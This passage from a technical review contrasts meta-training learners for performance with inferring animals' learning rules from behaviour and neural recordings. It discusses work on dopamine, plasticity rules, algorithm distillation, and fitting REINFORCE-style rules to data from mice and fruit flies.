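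Since the mice were already experts, these results can't show how their prefrontal cortex had learned to make the inference. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues proposed a different explanation from Wang and colleagues. In their model, a recurrent network represents the cortex and learns by gradient descent to predict the next observation from earlier observations and actions. A second, non-recurrent network represents the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum) and uses reward prediction errors to learn which action suits each situation. In this model, the cortex therefore learns to recognise the situation without dopamine.

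With all its weights fixed, the model used past rewards to track which port was likely to give a reward. Simulated dopamine stimulation affected its choices only when delivered straight after the first choice, as in the mice. The mice responded much more to rewards than to their absence, which the model did not at first reproduce. It did so after the researchers changed the network's input so that it received nothing on unrewarded steps.

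Kinds of training other than prediction can also produce such a network. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* describes recurrent networks that learned to predict reward in tasks for mice. In one task, no reward followed the odour 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone gave these networks states that resembled beliefs about the hidden stage of the task. Kim and colleagues used a third method, supervised learning, to train networks to imitate a statistical model's choices, and the networks' activity resembled that of the monkeys. Because all three methods can lead to similar activity, a resemblance between a trained network and a brain can't show how the brain was trained.

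Better evidence would come from studying animals while they are still learning how a task works, which many experiments don't do. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* found signs of inference in mice, but only after about ten days of preliminary training, by which time they may already have developed the ability. *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning* (Lee, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) compared mice that learned fixed links between odours and outcomes with mice for which those links changed, so it can address how experience produces rapid inference.

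Two other experiments support parts of the claim, though neither shows that dopamine tunes a recurrent prefrontal network. The first shows that dopamine can drive learning in the striatum. The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes how researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in the striatum while mice smelled an odour, and the responses of striatal neurons changed without any natural reward. The second shows that reward can shape how people learn. In *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process*, 80 people made reaching movements with misleading visual feedback. A score linked to payment then encouraged some of them to correct their movements more and others to correct them less. This separated the reward for learning from the error that drove it, and the study concluded that reinforcement learning can regulate how people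 learn movements.

Hattori and colleagues showed that slow improvement needs plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, but not which signal directs that plasticity. Wang and colleagues predicted in 2018 that disrupting dopamine signals during initial training would hinder the development of model-based behaviour. None of these studies tested this, and a positive result could still be hard to interpret. In the model of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, disrupting dopamine would also impair behaviour, because the basal ganglia could not learn how to use the information from the cortex. Experimenters would therefore also need to record the prefrontal cortex, to see whether it still learned to track the hidden state while dopamine was disrupted.

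## Why is training a good learner a different goal from finding a learner's rule?

Wang and colleagues trained their model of the prefrontal cortex to earn reward, and only afterwards compared it with monkeys, rats and people. Fitting a rule directly to data recorded from an animal can use almost the same code, but the resulting rule may have little in common with one trained for reward.

### The two objectives

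Training a good learner means choosing the meta-parameters φ to

minimise over φ the average, for τ drawn from p(τ), of L_eval(θ_τ(φ))

where θ_τ(φ) is again the set of parameters that the rule reaches on task τ. Inferring a learner's rule means choosing φ to

maximise over φ the sum, over all recorded trials t, of log P(y_t | x_t, θ_t(φ))

Here x_t is the stimulus on trial t, y_t is the animal's choice, and θ_t(φ) is the set of parameters the rule produces from the animal's earlier trials. If the data are neural activity instead of choices, the researcher can minimise the distance between the recorded and modelled activity.

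Both procedures can use an unroll and backpropagation through time. *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* (Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues, 2024) uses these methods to infer a rule from recordings.

Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, study mice that turn a wheel to report which side of a screen shows a stimulus. Their loss on each trial is

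−[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

where P is the model's probability of a rightward choice, and y is 1 if the mouse chose right and 0 if it chose left. If y stood for the correct side instead of the mouse's choice, minimising this loss would produce a rule that learns to answer correctly.

The two procedures also differ in where the learner's experience comes from. In meta-training, the agent makes its own choices, so changing φ changes the experience it learns from. In rule inference, the choices and rewards come from the recorded data. If the model gives a rightward choice a probability of 90% but the mouse goes left, the next update still uses the leftward choice and its outcome.

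| | Training a good learner | Inferring a learner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | tasks, often simulated in large numbers | a fixed record of one or more learners |
| Measure of success | reward or loss on the task | probability of the recorded choices, or distance from the recorded activity |
| Test of generalisation | performance on new tasks | held-out likelihood on other animals or later trials |
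| A mistake by the learner | a cost to reduce | an observation to predict |

Suppose a mouse errs on 30% of trials, with no pattern to its errors. The best model of the mouse assigns a 0.3 probability of error to every trial. A model that never erred would assign the mouse's errors a probability of zero, the worst possible likelihood.

Liu and colleagues call rule inference a "fundamentally different goal" from meta-learning and give three reasons why it is hard. Animals often learn in biased or suboptimal ways, their updates depend on stimuli as well as rewards, and many earlier methods assumed a fixed form for the rule or the policy. Only the first follows from the difference in goals, because an engineer who trains a learner also has to deal with stimuli and choose a flexible form for the rule.

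Mehta and colleagues argue that researchers must specify a task to train a rule for performance, but the task that a biological circuit performs may be unknown or poorly defined. Researchers can fit a rule to recordings without specifying a task.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner chooses correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The number w starts at 0, so the learner begins by guessing. After a correct choice, w changes by a, and after an error it changes by b. Neither a nor b can be larger than 0.1 in size.

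A higher w always means more correct choices, so the rule that earns the most reward is a = b = 0.1. After 20 trials w is 2, whatever the outcome of each trial, and the learner is correct 88% of the time.

Now suppose an animal uses a = 0.1 and b = −0.05, so that each error makes it slightly more likely to err again. Its first change in w is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.05, so the average change is 0.025. If we replace every change with its average, w reaches 0.72 after 20 trials, and the animal is then correct about 67% of the time.

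How well does each rule predict the animal's next choice? The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice, averaged over many such choices. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. The optimal rule gives a correct choice a probability of 0.881, but the animal makes one with probability 0.673, so the average cost is

0.673 × 0.127 + 0.327 × 2.127 = 0.78 nats

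The same calculation for three rules gives:

| Rule | Correct after 20 trials | Cost of predicting the animal's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best for reward: a = b = 0.1 | 88% | 0.78 nats |
| The animal's own: a = 0.1, b = −0.05 | 67% | 0.63 nats |
| No learning: a = b = 0 | 50% | 0.69 nats |

The optimal rule predicts the animal's choice worse than a model in which the animal never learns. It assigns too high a probability to the animal being right, so it is penalised heavily each time the animal is wrong.

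Maximising reward and maximising the likelihood of an animal's choices give different meta-gradients for b after a single error. Suppose b is 0 in the model and the animal gets its first trial wrong. Raising b increases the probability of a correct second choice, at a rate of 0.25 per unit of b, so an outer loop that maximises reward will always raise b. An outer loop that maximises the log-likelihood will raise b if the animal's second choice is correct (a derivative of 0.5) and lower b if it is wrong again (−0.5).

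Over many animals with b = −0.05, 48.75% of second choices after an error would be correct, and the derivatives would cancel out when the model's b was also −0.05. In a sample of 1,000 animals, about 488 choices would be correct, compared with 500 if errors had no effect. Chance alone typically shifts this count by about 16, so researchers need longer records to estimate b.

The negative b is relevant to real animals, since Liu and colleagues inferred that, after errors, mice made updates that lowered their accuracy. If an animal used the best possible rule, both objectives could lead to the same φ, but a researcher would have to examine the animal's behaviour to find out whether it used that rule.

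### Plasticity rules trained for performance

Much of the work on plasticity rules falls between the two goals. Researchers restrict the rule to quantities a synapse could plausibly use, as in rule inference, but train it to make a network perform well.

Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier began this work in 1990. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*, describe how this early work used the same rule to train several networks on separate tasks, then scored the rule by the sum of their losses. According to *Evolving to learn* (2020), early searches of this kind rediscovered mechanisms that resemble backpropagation. The result is impressive as engineering but gives biologists reason for caution, because a search for good performance may find backpropagation whether or not brains use it.

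In 2020, Confavreux and colleagues used a similar search to recover plasticity rules that were already known. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum point out that their objective functions were based on how those rules were known to behave. One well-known plasticity rule, Oja's rule, is

Δw = xy − y²w

where x is the activity of the neuron before the synapse and y that of the neuron after it. The first term strengthens the synapse when both neurons are active, and the second stops it from growing without limit. A neuron with many inputs that follow this rule comes to respond to the main direction in which its inputs vary. Knowing this, a researcher can score other rules by how well they find that direction. This is a useful test of the search method, but for an unknown rule in the brain, nobody can say in advance what the right score is.

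Even with the right score, we may not be able to identify the rule. With a single input fixed at x = 1 and a neuron whose output is y = w, Oja's rule becomes Δw = w(1 − w²), and a positive w settles at 1. Under the rule Δw = 1 − w, the weight also settles at 1, but starting from w = 0.1, its first change is about nine times as large as under Oja's rule. Both rules would get the same score if it were based only on the final weight, but a recording of the weight as it changed could distinguish them.

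Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum looked for a rule that nobody had specified in advance. Backpropagation sends errors back through a network along connections that mirror the forward ones, but experiments have not found such symmetry in the brain. A known alternative, feedback alignment, sends them back through fixed random connections. It works in shallow networks but learns slowly in deep ones.

They built a rule from ten candidate terms:

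Δw = θ₀F₀ + θ₁F₁ + … + θ₉F₉

Each term F combines activities, errors and the current weight, and all synapses share the same ten coefficients, which are the meta-parameters. The inner loop trained a five-layer network from random weights on 250 images, one at a time. The outer loop minimised the network's loss on other images from the same task, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero.

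With only its learning rate trained, feedback alignment reached about 25% accuracy and backpropagation about 70%. The ten-term rule came close to backpropagation after about 300 outer steps, and by about 600 only three terms still had coefficients clearly different from zero:

- the usual feedback alignment term, which multiplies the error of the neuron after the synapse by the activity of the neuron before it;
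- a term that multiplies the errors of the two neurons;
- Oja's rule.

The researchers then found that one addition, the product of errors, pulls the forward weights towards a mirror image of the random feedback connections, which makes the errors sent back more like those of backpropagation. In a three-layer network, it reduced the angle between the two error signals in one layer from 82° to 28°. The other addition, Oja's rule, hardly changes these angles, but it helps the early layers extract more distinct features from the images.

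These results show that a fairly simple rule can overcome a problem that some theorists thought would prevent deep learning in the brain. But the loss didn't include any brain recordings, so the results can't show that real synapses follow this rule. They do suggest that physiologists could try to test whether the same neuron carries both its activity and its error, which would make the rule local.

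Some choices in such studies are unrelated to biology. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) also trains plasticity coefficients on classification loss. Its networks use a smooth version of the ReLU activation function because the meta-gradient requires a function that can be differentiated twice.

A more recent example fixes the form of the plasticity rule and trains the network around it. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, use a rule with three factors:

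P(t + 1) = λP(t) + ηm × (activity after the synapse) × (activity before it)

P is the changeable part of a synapse's strength, λ is its decay rate and η is a learning rate. A second network computes m, which plays the role of dopamine, from the main network's activity and feedback on its answer. Gradient descent in the outer loop trains λ, η and all the fixed weights, so the networks also learn when to change their synapses.

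One of the tasks was transitive inference, which people and many animals can do. The network receives pairs of adjacent items from a hidden ranking of eight, such as A and B or B and C, and learns which one ranks higher. It must then pick the higher-ranked of two items that did not appear together earlier, such as B and E. AutoHebb networks succeeded and outperformed the other learning models in the study.

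Levine and colleagues suggest using AutoHebb to generate hypotheses about biological learning. They aim to match brain data more closely, but they concentrated on making the networks easier to analyse and useful for more tasks. Success at a task wouldn't show that animals learn in this way, because many different learners could succeed. To find out, researchers could check whether the networks make errors on the same pairs as animals and improve at the same rate.

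A single research programme can pursue both goals. In the seminar *Meta-learning functional plasticity rules in neural networks*, Vogels described deducing plasticity rules either from a human-designed loss function or directly from data. Both approaches are called meta-learning, so readers have to check what the loss compares the network with.

### Meta-learned models of human cognition

Psychologists have long explained behaviour by asking what the best behaviour would be. In a rational analysis, the researcher specifies a person's goal and environment, derives the optimal solution, compares it with what people do and revises the assumptions if necessary. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes using meta-learned networks to derive the optimal solution.

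Their example is a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, with lengths of 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose the average length of a species varies around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction of

(10/9 + 43/4) / (1/9 + 3/4) = 13.8 cm

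This prediction is a little below the three insects' average of 14.3 cm, because most species are shorter. A recurrent network can learn to make nearly the same prediction by training on sequences of lengths from many species.

Training this network also maximises a likelihood, the probability it assigns to the next insect's length. To infer the biologist's rule, we would instead maximise the probability of the biologist's guess. If biologists usually guessed 14.3 cm, we could not learn that by training the network on insect lengths.

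The researcher uses human data later, to compare the trained network with people and change its training. If people guess 14.3 cm, for example, the researcher might train another network on species whose average lengths vary much more widely. The outer loop still optimises performance, while the researcher adjusts the task distribution so that the network's behaviour matches people's.

This approach has some advantages over deriving the optimal solution by hand, because Bayes' rule is often too difficult to calculate exactly, and sometimes nobody can write down the probabilities it needs. Binz and colleagues describe a model of how people learn mathematical functions, built on the assumption that 98.8% of functions are linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% of other kinds. The model worked well, but nobody knows how common these functions are in people's lives. A network needs only examples, so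 researchers could train it on a collection of real problems. But the choice of examples is still an assumption, as are the network's design and training method.

Researchers can also limit the network's resources. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network with just one hidden unit to judge probabilities, and it showed several human biases, including a tendency to neglect how common something is. Binz and colleagues limited the number of bits needed to describe the network's weights. Their network relied on the most informative feature alone when that feature was identified, and weighted all features equally when it was given only whether each one counted for or against an option. People used the same shortcuts in the same situations.

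The model predicted when people would use each shortcut, which is better evidence than a resemblance found afterwards. Its success also means that suboptimal behaviour does not rule out an optimality model, since the behaviour may be the best available with limited resources. But such models are harder to refute when researchers can choose both the tasks and the limits, because almost any bias might be optimal under some combination of the two. The explanation is therefore convincing only if the same assumptions also predict new behaviour.

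Kumar and colleagues found that training meta-learned agents for reward alone did not make them learn as people do. The researchers compared tasks generated by simple abstract rules with tasks that had similar statistics but no such structure. People found the structured tasks easier, whereas the agents found the unstructured ones easier, even after training only on structured tasks. The agents became more like people when they were also trained to reproduce people's descriptions of the tasks.

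Binz and colleagues note that psychologists can use meta-learning to study how people become better learners or to build a learner to compare with people. They focus on the second use and set aside how people acquired their abilities. A good match between the learner and people would therefore support a claim about what people's learning achieves, but would not show which update rule produces it. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) continues this work, using published data from five research groups and priors taken from language models.

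### Copying a learner from its history

Algorithm distillation reverses the combination. It uses the objective of rule inference to build a good learner. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything each agent saw, did and received. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

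−(sum over tasks and steps of log P(action | history so far))

This is the rule-inference objective, with an artificial learner in place of the animal. The agents improve during each history, so the transformer can predict their actions well only if it also predicts how they improve. When Laskin and colleagues gave the trained transformer a new task, it improved by trial and error with its weights fixed.

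A transformer trained only on the actions of agents that had already mastered their tasks mostly failed to learn new tasks. The history in a transformer's context also had to be long enough to show improvement. In one test, near-optimal learning required two to four episodes of context.

Copying a learner can even work better than training for reward. In a ten-armed bandit, the rewards were usually on odd-numbered arms during training and on even-numbered arms in the test. RL², which was trained for reward, did well only when the rewards stayed on the odd arms. The transformer had copied UCB, which treats all arms alike, and did nearly as well as UCB in both cases. RL² had learned a strategy suited to its training tasks, while the transformer seems to have kept some of UCB's generality.

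Laskin and colleagues still judged their method by the rewards it earned, and this affected how they prepared the training data. In one experiment, they trained agents for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 tasks in which the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. They kept only every tenth episode, so the transformer's training data showed the same improvement in 200 episodes. The transformer learned much faster than the algorithm it had copied.

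This is an excellent result for an engineer, but a neuroscientist who deleted nine tenths of the record would misjudge how fast an animal learns by roughly a factor of ten.

Later work also edits the histories. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) lists methods that filter them, add noise or rearrange episodes to make improvement easier to learn. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes the aim as inducing the underlying learning rule from data, but the purpose is to solve new problems, so a faithful copy of the original learner is useful only as far as it helps solve them.

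Even a perfect copy of the original algorithm's behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal its update rule. The transformer maps a history to the probability of each action, while the original algorithm changed its weights by gradient descent. Two learners can make the same choices after every history and still store what they have learned in different ways.

The number of training tasks also matters. The game with the key and the door has 6,561 possible tasks. Transformers trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not learn new ones, and the best results came from training on 1,212 or 2,424. Neuroscientists often have records of many animals learning a single task, as in the data Liu and colleagues used. A model may fit such records very well but fail to predict how the same animals would learn a different task.

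### Has evolution already done the optimising?

One argument for treating the two goals as one is that natural selection works somewhat like the outer loop in meta-learning. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that learned badly tended to leave fewer offspring, so the rule that learns best should be a good guess at the rule that animals use.

An outer loop fits a rule to a distribution of tasks, and nobody knows which tasks shaped the mouse's learning rule. They did not include turning a wheel to report the position of a pattern on a screen. Strengthening a choice that has just failed is a mistake in that task, but in the wild, where a good feeding place is sometimes empty, an animal that persists after one failure may do better than one that gives up.

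We also don't know how much energy an animal uses to change its synapses, and this can change which rule is best. In the worked example, the rule a = b = 0.1 gives an average of 14.1 correct choices in 20 trials, against 10 for guessing. Suppose that each change of 0.1 in w uses as much energy as 0.3 of a reward provides. Learning then uses the energy of 6 rewards over the 20 trials and leaves 8.1, so an animal that never learned would do better. Over 200 trials, the learner would keep about 133 rewards and the guesser 100. Which rule is better therefore depends on how much energy it takes to change a synapse and how long the task lasts. Lange and Sprekeler found that lifetime mattered in a similar way for their networks, some of which did best by not learning.

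The mechanisms that animals have also constrain evolution. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) criticise standard optimality models for ignoring these mechanisms and implicitly assuming that learning and other psychological processes do not prevent animals from reaching the best behaviour.

For example, suppose a bird can feed at a safe patch that always gives 1 seed, or at a risky one that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The bird remembers only the latest result from each patch and goes wherever that result was higher. Eventually it finds the risky patch empty and stays at the safe patch forever, although the risky one gives 50% more on average. Researchers call this the hot-stove effect. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, a study of house sparrows, discusses this effect and describes the evolution of learning mechanisms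 that produce suboptimal behaviour as a challenging problem.

Some biologists have argued that evolution should favour learning rules that lead to evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rival can displace once nearly everyone uses them. O'Connor (2015), in *Evolving to Generalize*, points out that many kinds of animals apply what they learn about one stimulus to similar ones, and that in models of games this habit can't lead to such a strategy. O'Connor's explanation is that generalising gives up some precision for speed. An animal that treats similar berries alike will make some errors, but it doesn't have to learn about each kind separately.

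Under this explanation, evolution still favours useful learning, but the earlier argument was based on the wrong benefit. A biologist who started from the supposedly optimal rule would have ruled out a form of learning found throughout the animal kingdom.

Optimising a model for a task can still suggest hypotheses about biology. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* argues that if a biological feature appears in a model optimised for a task, this is good evidence that the feature helps with the task. For example, the rule of Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum gives physiologists a reason to look for synapses that respond to the product of two errors. If they found none, they could reject the rule as an account of the synapses they examined, however well it trains networks.

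Optimality can also serve as a prior, a preference that the data may overrule. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, developed a way to do this and demonstrated it on data from the visual cortex. Applied to a learning rule, a prior of this kind would give each φ a probability proportional to

e^(βU(φ))

where U(φ) measures how well the rule performs and β sets how strongly the prior favours good performance. With β = 0, only the data count. With a very large β, the estimate stays close to the optimal rule unless there are many data.

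In the worked example, let U be the probability of a correct choice after 20 trials. U is 0.88 for the optimal rule and 0.67 for the animal's. With β = 10, the prior makes the optimal rule about eight times as probable as the animal's. Each choice recorded at the 20-trial point favours the animal's rule by 0.15 nats on average, so it would take one choice from each of about 14 animals to offset the prior. With β = 100, it would take about 140 animals.

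With the method of Młynarski and colleagues, researchers can also infer from the data how close a system is to the optimum, instead of assuming that it is close. They still have to choose U. If they leave out a penalty that mattered in the animal's evolution, the prior will favour the wrong rule, and a small data set may not be enough to correct the error.

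## How is a learning rule estimated from an animal's behaviour or neural activity?

Researchers can't yet measure the strengths of many synapses while an animal learns, so they have to infer the update rule from its effects on behaviour or neural activity.

### The procedure

Much of this work uses the task in which mice turn a wheel to report the side of a pattern. All the members of the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, teach it to their mice. The pattern is sometimes very faint, and a correct answer earns a drink. For this task, the procedure goes like this:

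1. Choose a model of how weights produce choices. The usual one is logistic: the probability of a rightward choice is 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁s + w₂))). Here s is the contrast of the pattern, positive on the right and negative on the left. The stimulus weight w₁ sets how strongly the pattern affects the choice, and w₂ is a bias towards one side.
2. Choose a family of update rules. This can be a formula with a few unknown numbers or a neural network with thousands. Either way, the unknowns are the meta-parameters φ.
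3. Run the model through the animal's record. On each trial, the model calculates the probability of each choice, and the rule then changes the weights using the stimulus, choice and reward in the record.
4. Compare the model with the record by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the animal's choices.
5. Adjust φ by gradient descent to raise this sum, and return to step 3.
6. Calculate the held-out likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to data not used in the fit.

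For neural activity, the model in step 1 produces firing rates instead of choices, and step 4 measures how far those rates are from the recorded ones.

### Rules of a fixed form

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, started from a formula that engineers already used. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is a simple way to learn a policy from reward. In this task it changes each weight by

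αrc(1 − p)x

where α is the learning rate and r is 1 after a correct choice and 0 after an error. The choice c is +1 for right and −1 for left, and p is the probability that the model gave to that choice. The input x is the contrast s for the stimulus weight and 1 for the bias. On average, these changes follow the gradient of the expected reward. The rule makes rewarded choices more likely, with larger changes when the choice was unexpected, and changes nothing after an error.

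A common extension replaces r with r − β, where β is a baseline that the reward has to exceed. Take a mouse with a stimulus weight of 1 and no bias that sees a pattern of contrast 0.5 on the right. It chooses right with a probability of 62%. The stimulus weight then changes as follows:

| Baseline β | After a correct choice (right) | After an error (left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.19α | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.09α | +0.16α |
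| −0.2 | +0.23α | −0.06α |

If the baseline is positive, the mouse learns from its error. A negative baseline makes even an unrewarded choice count as slightly rewarding, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat the error.

Ashwood and colleagues fitted such rules to 78,000 choices by 13 mice. Their method also lets the weights drift at random, so it estimates the most probable path of the weights along with the rule's parameters. It can split each weight change into a part due to learning and a part due to noise. In tests on simulated mice, it recovered the weights and the learning rates.

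With plain REINFORCE and a single learning rate, only 30% of the mice's weight changes, on average, lay in the direction that the rule prescribed. With a separate learning rate and baseline for each weight, the figure was 92%. These percentages describe estimated weight changes, not the share of choices that the rule predicts, and the estimates depend partly on which rule the researchers assume.

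The bias had a higher learning rate than the stimulus weight in every mouse. With unequal learning rates, a mouse does not take the steepest path towards more reward, even if each weight moves in a helpful direction. The baselines were often negative or greater than 1, and when a baseline is greater than 1, a correct choice weakens the tendency to repeat it. The rule with baselines also accounted for most of the weight changes in rats that learned to compare the loudness of two tones. But when the researchers compared it with two close relatives of REINFORCE, the best rule varied considerably from mouse to mouse.

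### Letting the data choose the terms

A fixed formula can only reveal what its designer thought to include. Mehta and colleagues let the change in a synapse depend in almost any way on the activity x before it, the activity y after it and its present strength w. In one version, the rule is a truncated Taylor series, a sum of simple products:

Δw = sum of φ_abc x^a y^b w^c, with a, b and c each 0, 1 or 2

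This gives 27 possible terms, each with its own coefficient. Oja's rule, Δw = xy − y²w, is the case where φ₁₁₀ is 1, φ₀₂₁ is −1 and the other coefficients are 0. In the other version, a small neural network computes Δw. The series is easier to interpret because each coefficient belongs to a known term, but the network can represent rules that no short series fits well.

To test the method, the researchers simulated a layer of 1,000 neurons whose synapses followed Oja's rule. They then fitted the series to the neurons' activity by backpropagation through time. Although the fitting procedure had no access to the synaptic weights, the two coefficients of Oja's rule approached 1 and −1 and the others approached 0. The inferred weights were still accurate when the procedure used the activity of only half the neurons.

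Earlier methods made less use of the course of learning. In 2015, for example, Lim and colleagues inferred a rule from the distribution of firing rates before and after an animal had seen stimuli many times. Mehta and colleagues compare the model with the recording at every step, so a rule has to reproduce the course of learning as well as its result. But they used only simulated neurons for this test, and they gave the model the same architecture as the network that produced the data, although nobody knows the wiring of a real mammalian circuit that precisely.

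Choices contain much less information than recordings of a thousand neurons. For a test on behaviour, the researchers simulated an animal that accepts or rejects odours, and gave the fitting procedure only these yes-or-no decisions. The true rule was

Δw = x(R − E)

where R is the reward and E is the average reward over the last ten trials. With reward as a fourth variable, the series has 81 terms. Over 240 trials per simulated animal, the method picked out the correct term, although it underestimated its size. The version with a neural network predicted the decisions slightly better than the series did.

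### Forgetting in fruit flies

Mehta and colleagues then used choices from 18 real fruit flies. Each fly walked in a Y-shaped chamber with clean air in one arm and a different odour in each of the other two. A fly chose an odour by walking to the end of its arm, and received a reward with a probability that depended on the odour. These probabilities changed between blocks of 80 trials. The researchers modelled synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning and memory.

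Rajagopalan and colleagues had earlier analysed these flies using logistic regression. That method is fast, but it can't handle a rule in which the change in a synapse depends on the synapse's present strength, w, because every update then affects all the later ones. Mehta and colleagues used backpropagation through time, which can, to compare a rule that depended only on odour and reward with one that also had a term for w.

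The extra term improved the fit (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵). Its coefficient was negative, so a synapse weakens in proportion to its strength and the fly gradually forgets. The coefficient was also fairly small, which suggests that forgetting is somewhat slower than learning. This agrees with experiments on how long flies remember odours.

The p-value overstates the evidence, because a rule with an additional term can almost always fit the same choices at least as well as a rule without it. A better test is to fit the rule to the first part of a fly's record and predict the rest. For some flies, the predictions were nearly as good as the original fit, and the decay term improved them. For others, the fitted rule predicted the later choices worse than a model with no learning, and Mehta and colleagues could not explain why. The decay coefficient was negative in both groups, so a different estimate of forgetting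 doesn't seem to be the reason.

Decay can also explain why a fly loses its preference for an odour that is no longer rewarded, which the earlier analysis had attributed to expectations. If a synapse changes only by xR, it can become stronger but never weaker, so the preference would never fade. Subtracting the expected reward solves this because a missing reward then counts as negative, but decay solves it too. With Δw = 0.1R − 0.02w, for example, a synapse settles at an average strength of 4 if its odour gives a reward of 1 on 80% of trials, and falls to an average of 1 if this drops to 20%.

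The evidence that flies calculate an expected reward is weaker than the evidence for decay. When the researchers included decay in both rules, the one with expected reward fitted most flies better, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.067). Data from more flies could settle whether they calculate an expected reward.

### A neural network as the update rule

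Mice in the wheel task have to learn a new mapping from stimuli to actions, which researchers call de novo learning. This is more basic than learning which of two odours is currently rewarded. Liu and colleagues inferred the mice's learning rule with very few assumptions about its form. They kept the logistic model of choice, so that its weights still have a clear meaning, and used a neural network to calculate how the weights change.

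In the first of two versions, a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 32 units receives the stimulus, choice, reward and current weights, and outputs the change in the weights. This version has no memory, so its update depends only on the current trial. In the second, a recurrent network of 32 units processes the same inputs first, and its state carries information from one trial to the next.

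The researchers tried both versions on simulated mice that learned by a known rule. When the rule was REINFORCE, the feedforward version discovered its main features:

- The weight changes more when the pattern has a higher contrast.
- Learning slows down as the stimulus weight grows.
- Nothing changes after an error.

The error in the inferred rule fell steadily as the number of simulated mice rose from 10 to 1,000. The researchers then changed the simulated rule so that each update also depended on the previous ten trials, which made updates larger after a run of rewards. The recurrent version reproduced this, but the feedforward version could not.

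For real data, they used the first 10,000 trials of 12 mice. They fitted the rule to some of the mice and used it to predict the choices of others. These are the held-out log-likelihoods, summed over all the mice, with higher (less negative) numbers better. The last column converts each into the typical probability, a geometric mean, that the model gave to the choice a mouse made:

| Update rule | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability |
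|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, baseline not allowed to be negative | −68,532 | 56.5% |
| REINFORCE | −60,576 | 60.4% |
| Feedforward network | −60,360 | 60.5% |
| Feedforward network, with choices also affected by the previous trial | −60,168 | 60.6% |
| Recurrent network | −59,892 | 60.7% |

Guessing would give a log-likelihood of about −83,200. The recurrent network beat the feedforward one consistently across mice (p = 2 × 10⁻⁸), and still did when both had the same number of parameters, but its advantage per choice is tiny. REINFORCE already achieves most of what the networks do if its baseline can be negative. Forbidding a negative baseline lowers the log-likelihood by almost 8,000, while replacing REINFORCE with a recurrent network raises it by only 684.

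The networks are valuable mainly because they were not built to use a negative baseline. Both learned an update rule in which an error reduces the stimulus weight and so makes the mouse less accurate. The size of the update also differs between correct choices and errors, and between patterns on the left and on the right.

In the recurrent network, the change in stimulus weight also depended on reward history. The weight changed more if the previous trials had all earned rewards than if none had, and this difference was larger for runs of two or four previous trials than for a single one. Rewards from about 30 trials earlier still had a detectable effect.

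Differences in learning speed between the real mice probably don't explain this pattern. Fast learners collect more rewards and also make larger updates, so in pooled data a run of rewards might simply be a sign of a fast learner. Liu and colleagues tested this by simulating a mixed group of fast and slow mice that all used ordinary REINFORCE, and the recurrent network showed no consistent effect of reward history in that group.

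### Do errors really make mice worse?

Pooling gives the networks enough data, but it hides differences between animals. Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, instead fitted a fixed formula to each of 31 mice separately. Each mouse had typically trained for 22 days and made about 12,700 choices. The formula was REINFORCE with a baseline, a decay term and random drift, and it described changes in five weights: two for patterns (one per side), a bias, and two for the effects of the previous trial's choice and correct side. Each weight had its own learning rate, baseline, decay and amount of drift.

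The baseline was again negative (p < 0.001), even though Geadah and Pillow's model included a decay term for forgetting and a term for the habit of repeating the last choice. Liu and colleagues had suggested that either could explain the apparent harm from errors, and this result makes both explanations less likely. Removing the decay term did not significantly worsen the fit, so these mice, unlike the flies, showed no clear sign of steady forgetting.

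Geadah and Pillow also checked the raw data and found that mice were less likely than usual to be correct just after an error. This check is less convincing because mice make most of their errors early in training and during periods of inattention, when the next choice is also more likely to be wrong, whether or not they learned anything from the error.

Each mouse tended to learn one side faster than the other, but the preferred side was left about as often as right. The negative baseline strengthens this preference. For instance, if a mouse that keeps choosing right does so when the pattern is on the left, it becomes even more inclined to choose right, despite getting no reward. Early in training, both stimulus weights moved towards the preferred side.

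REINFORCE adjusts a policy directly, while many models of animals learn the value of each option from prediction errors. Geadah and Pillow compared simple versions of the two and found that the policy rule fitted better. They also proved that the two models can make choices in the same way, so the better fit probably comes from the difference in how they learn. More elaborate value-learning rules might do better than the one they tested.

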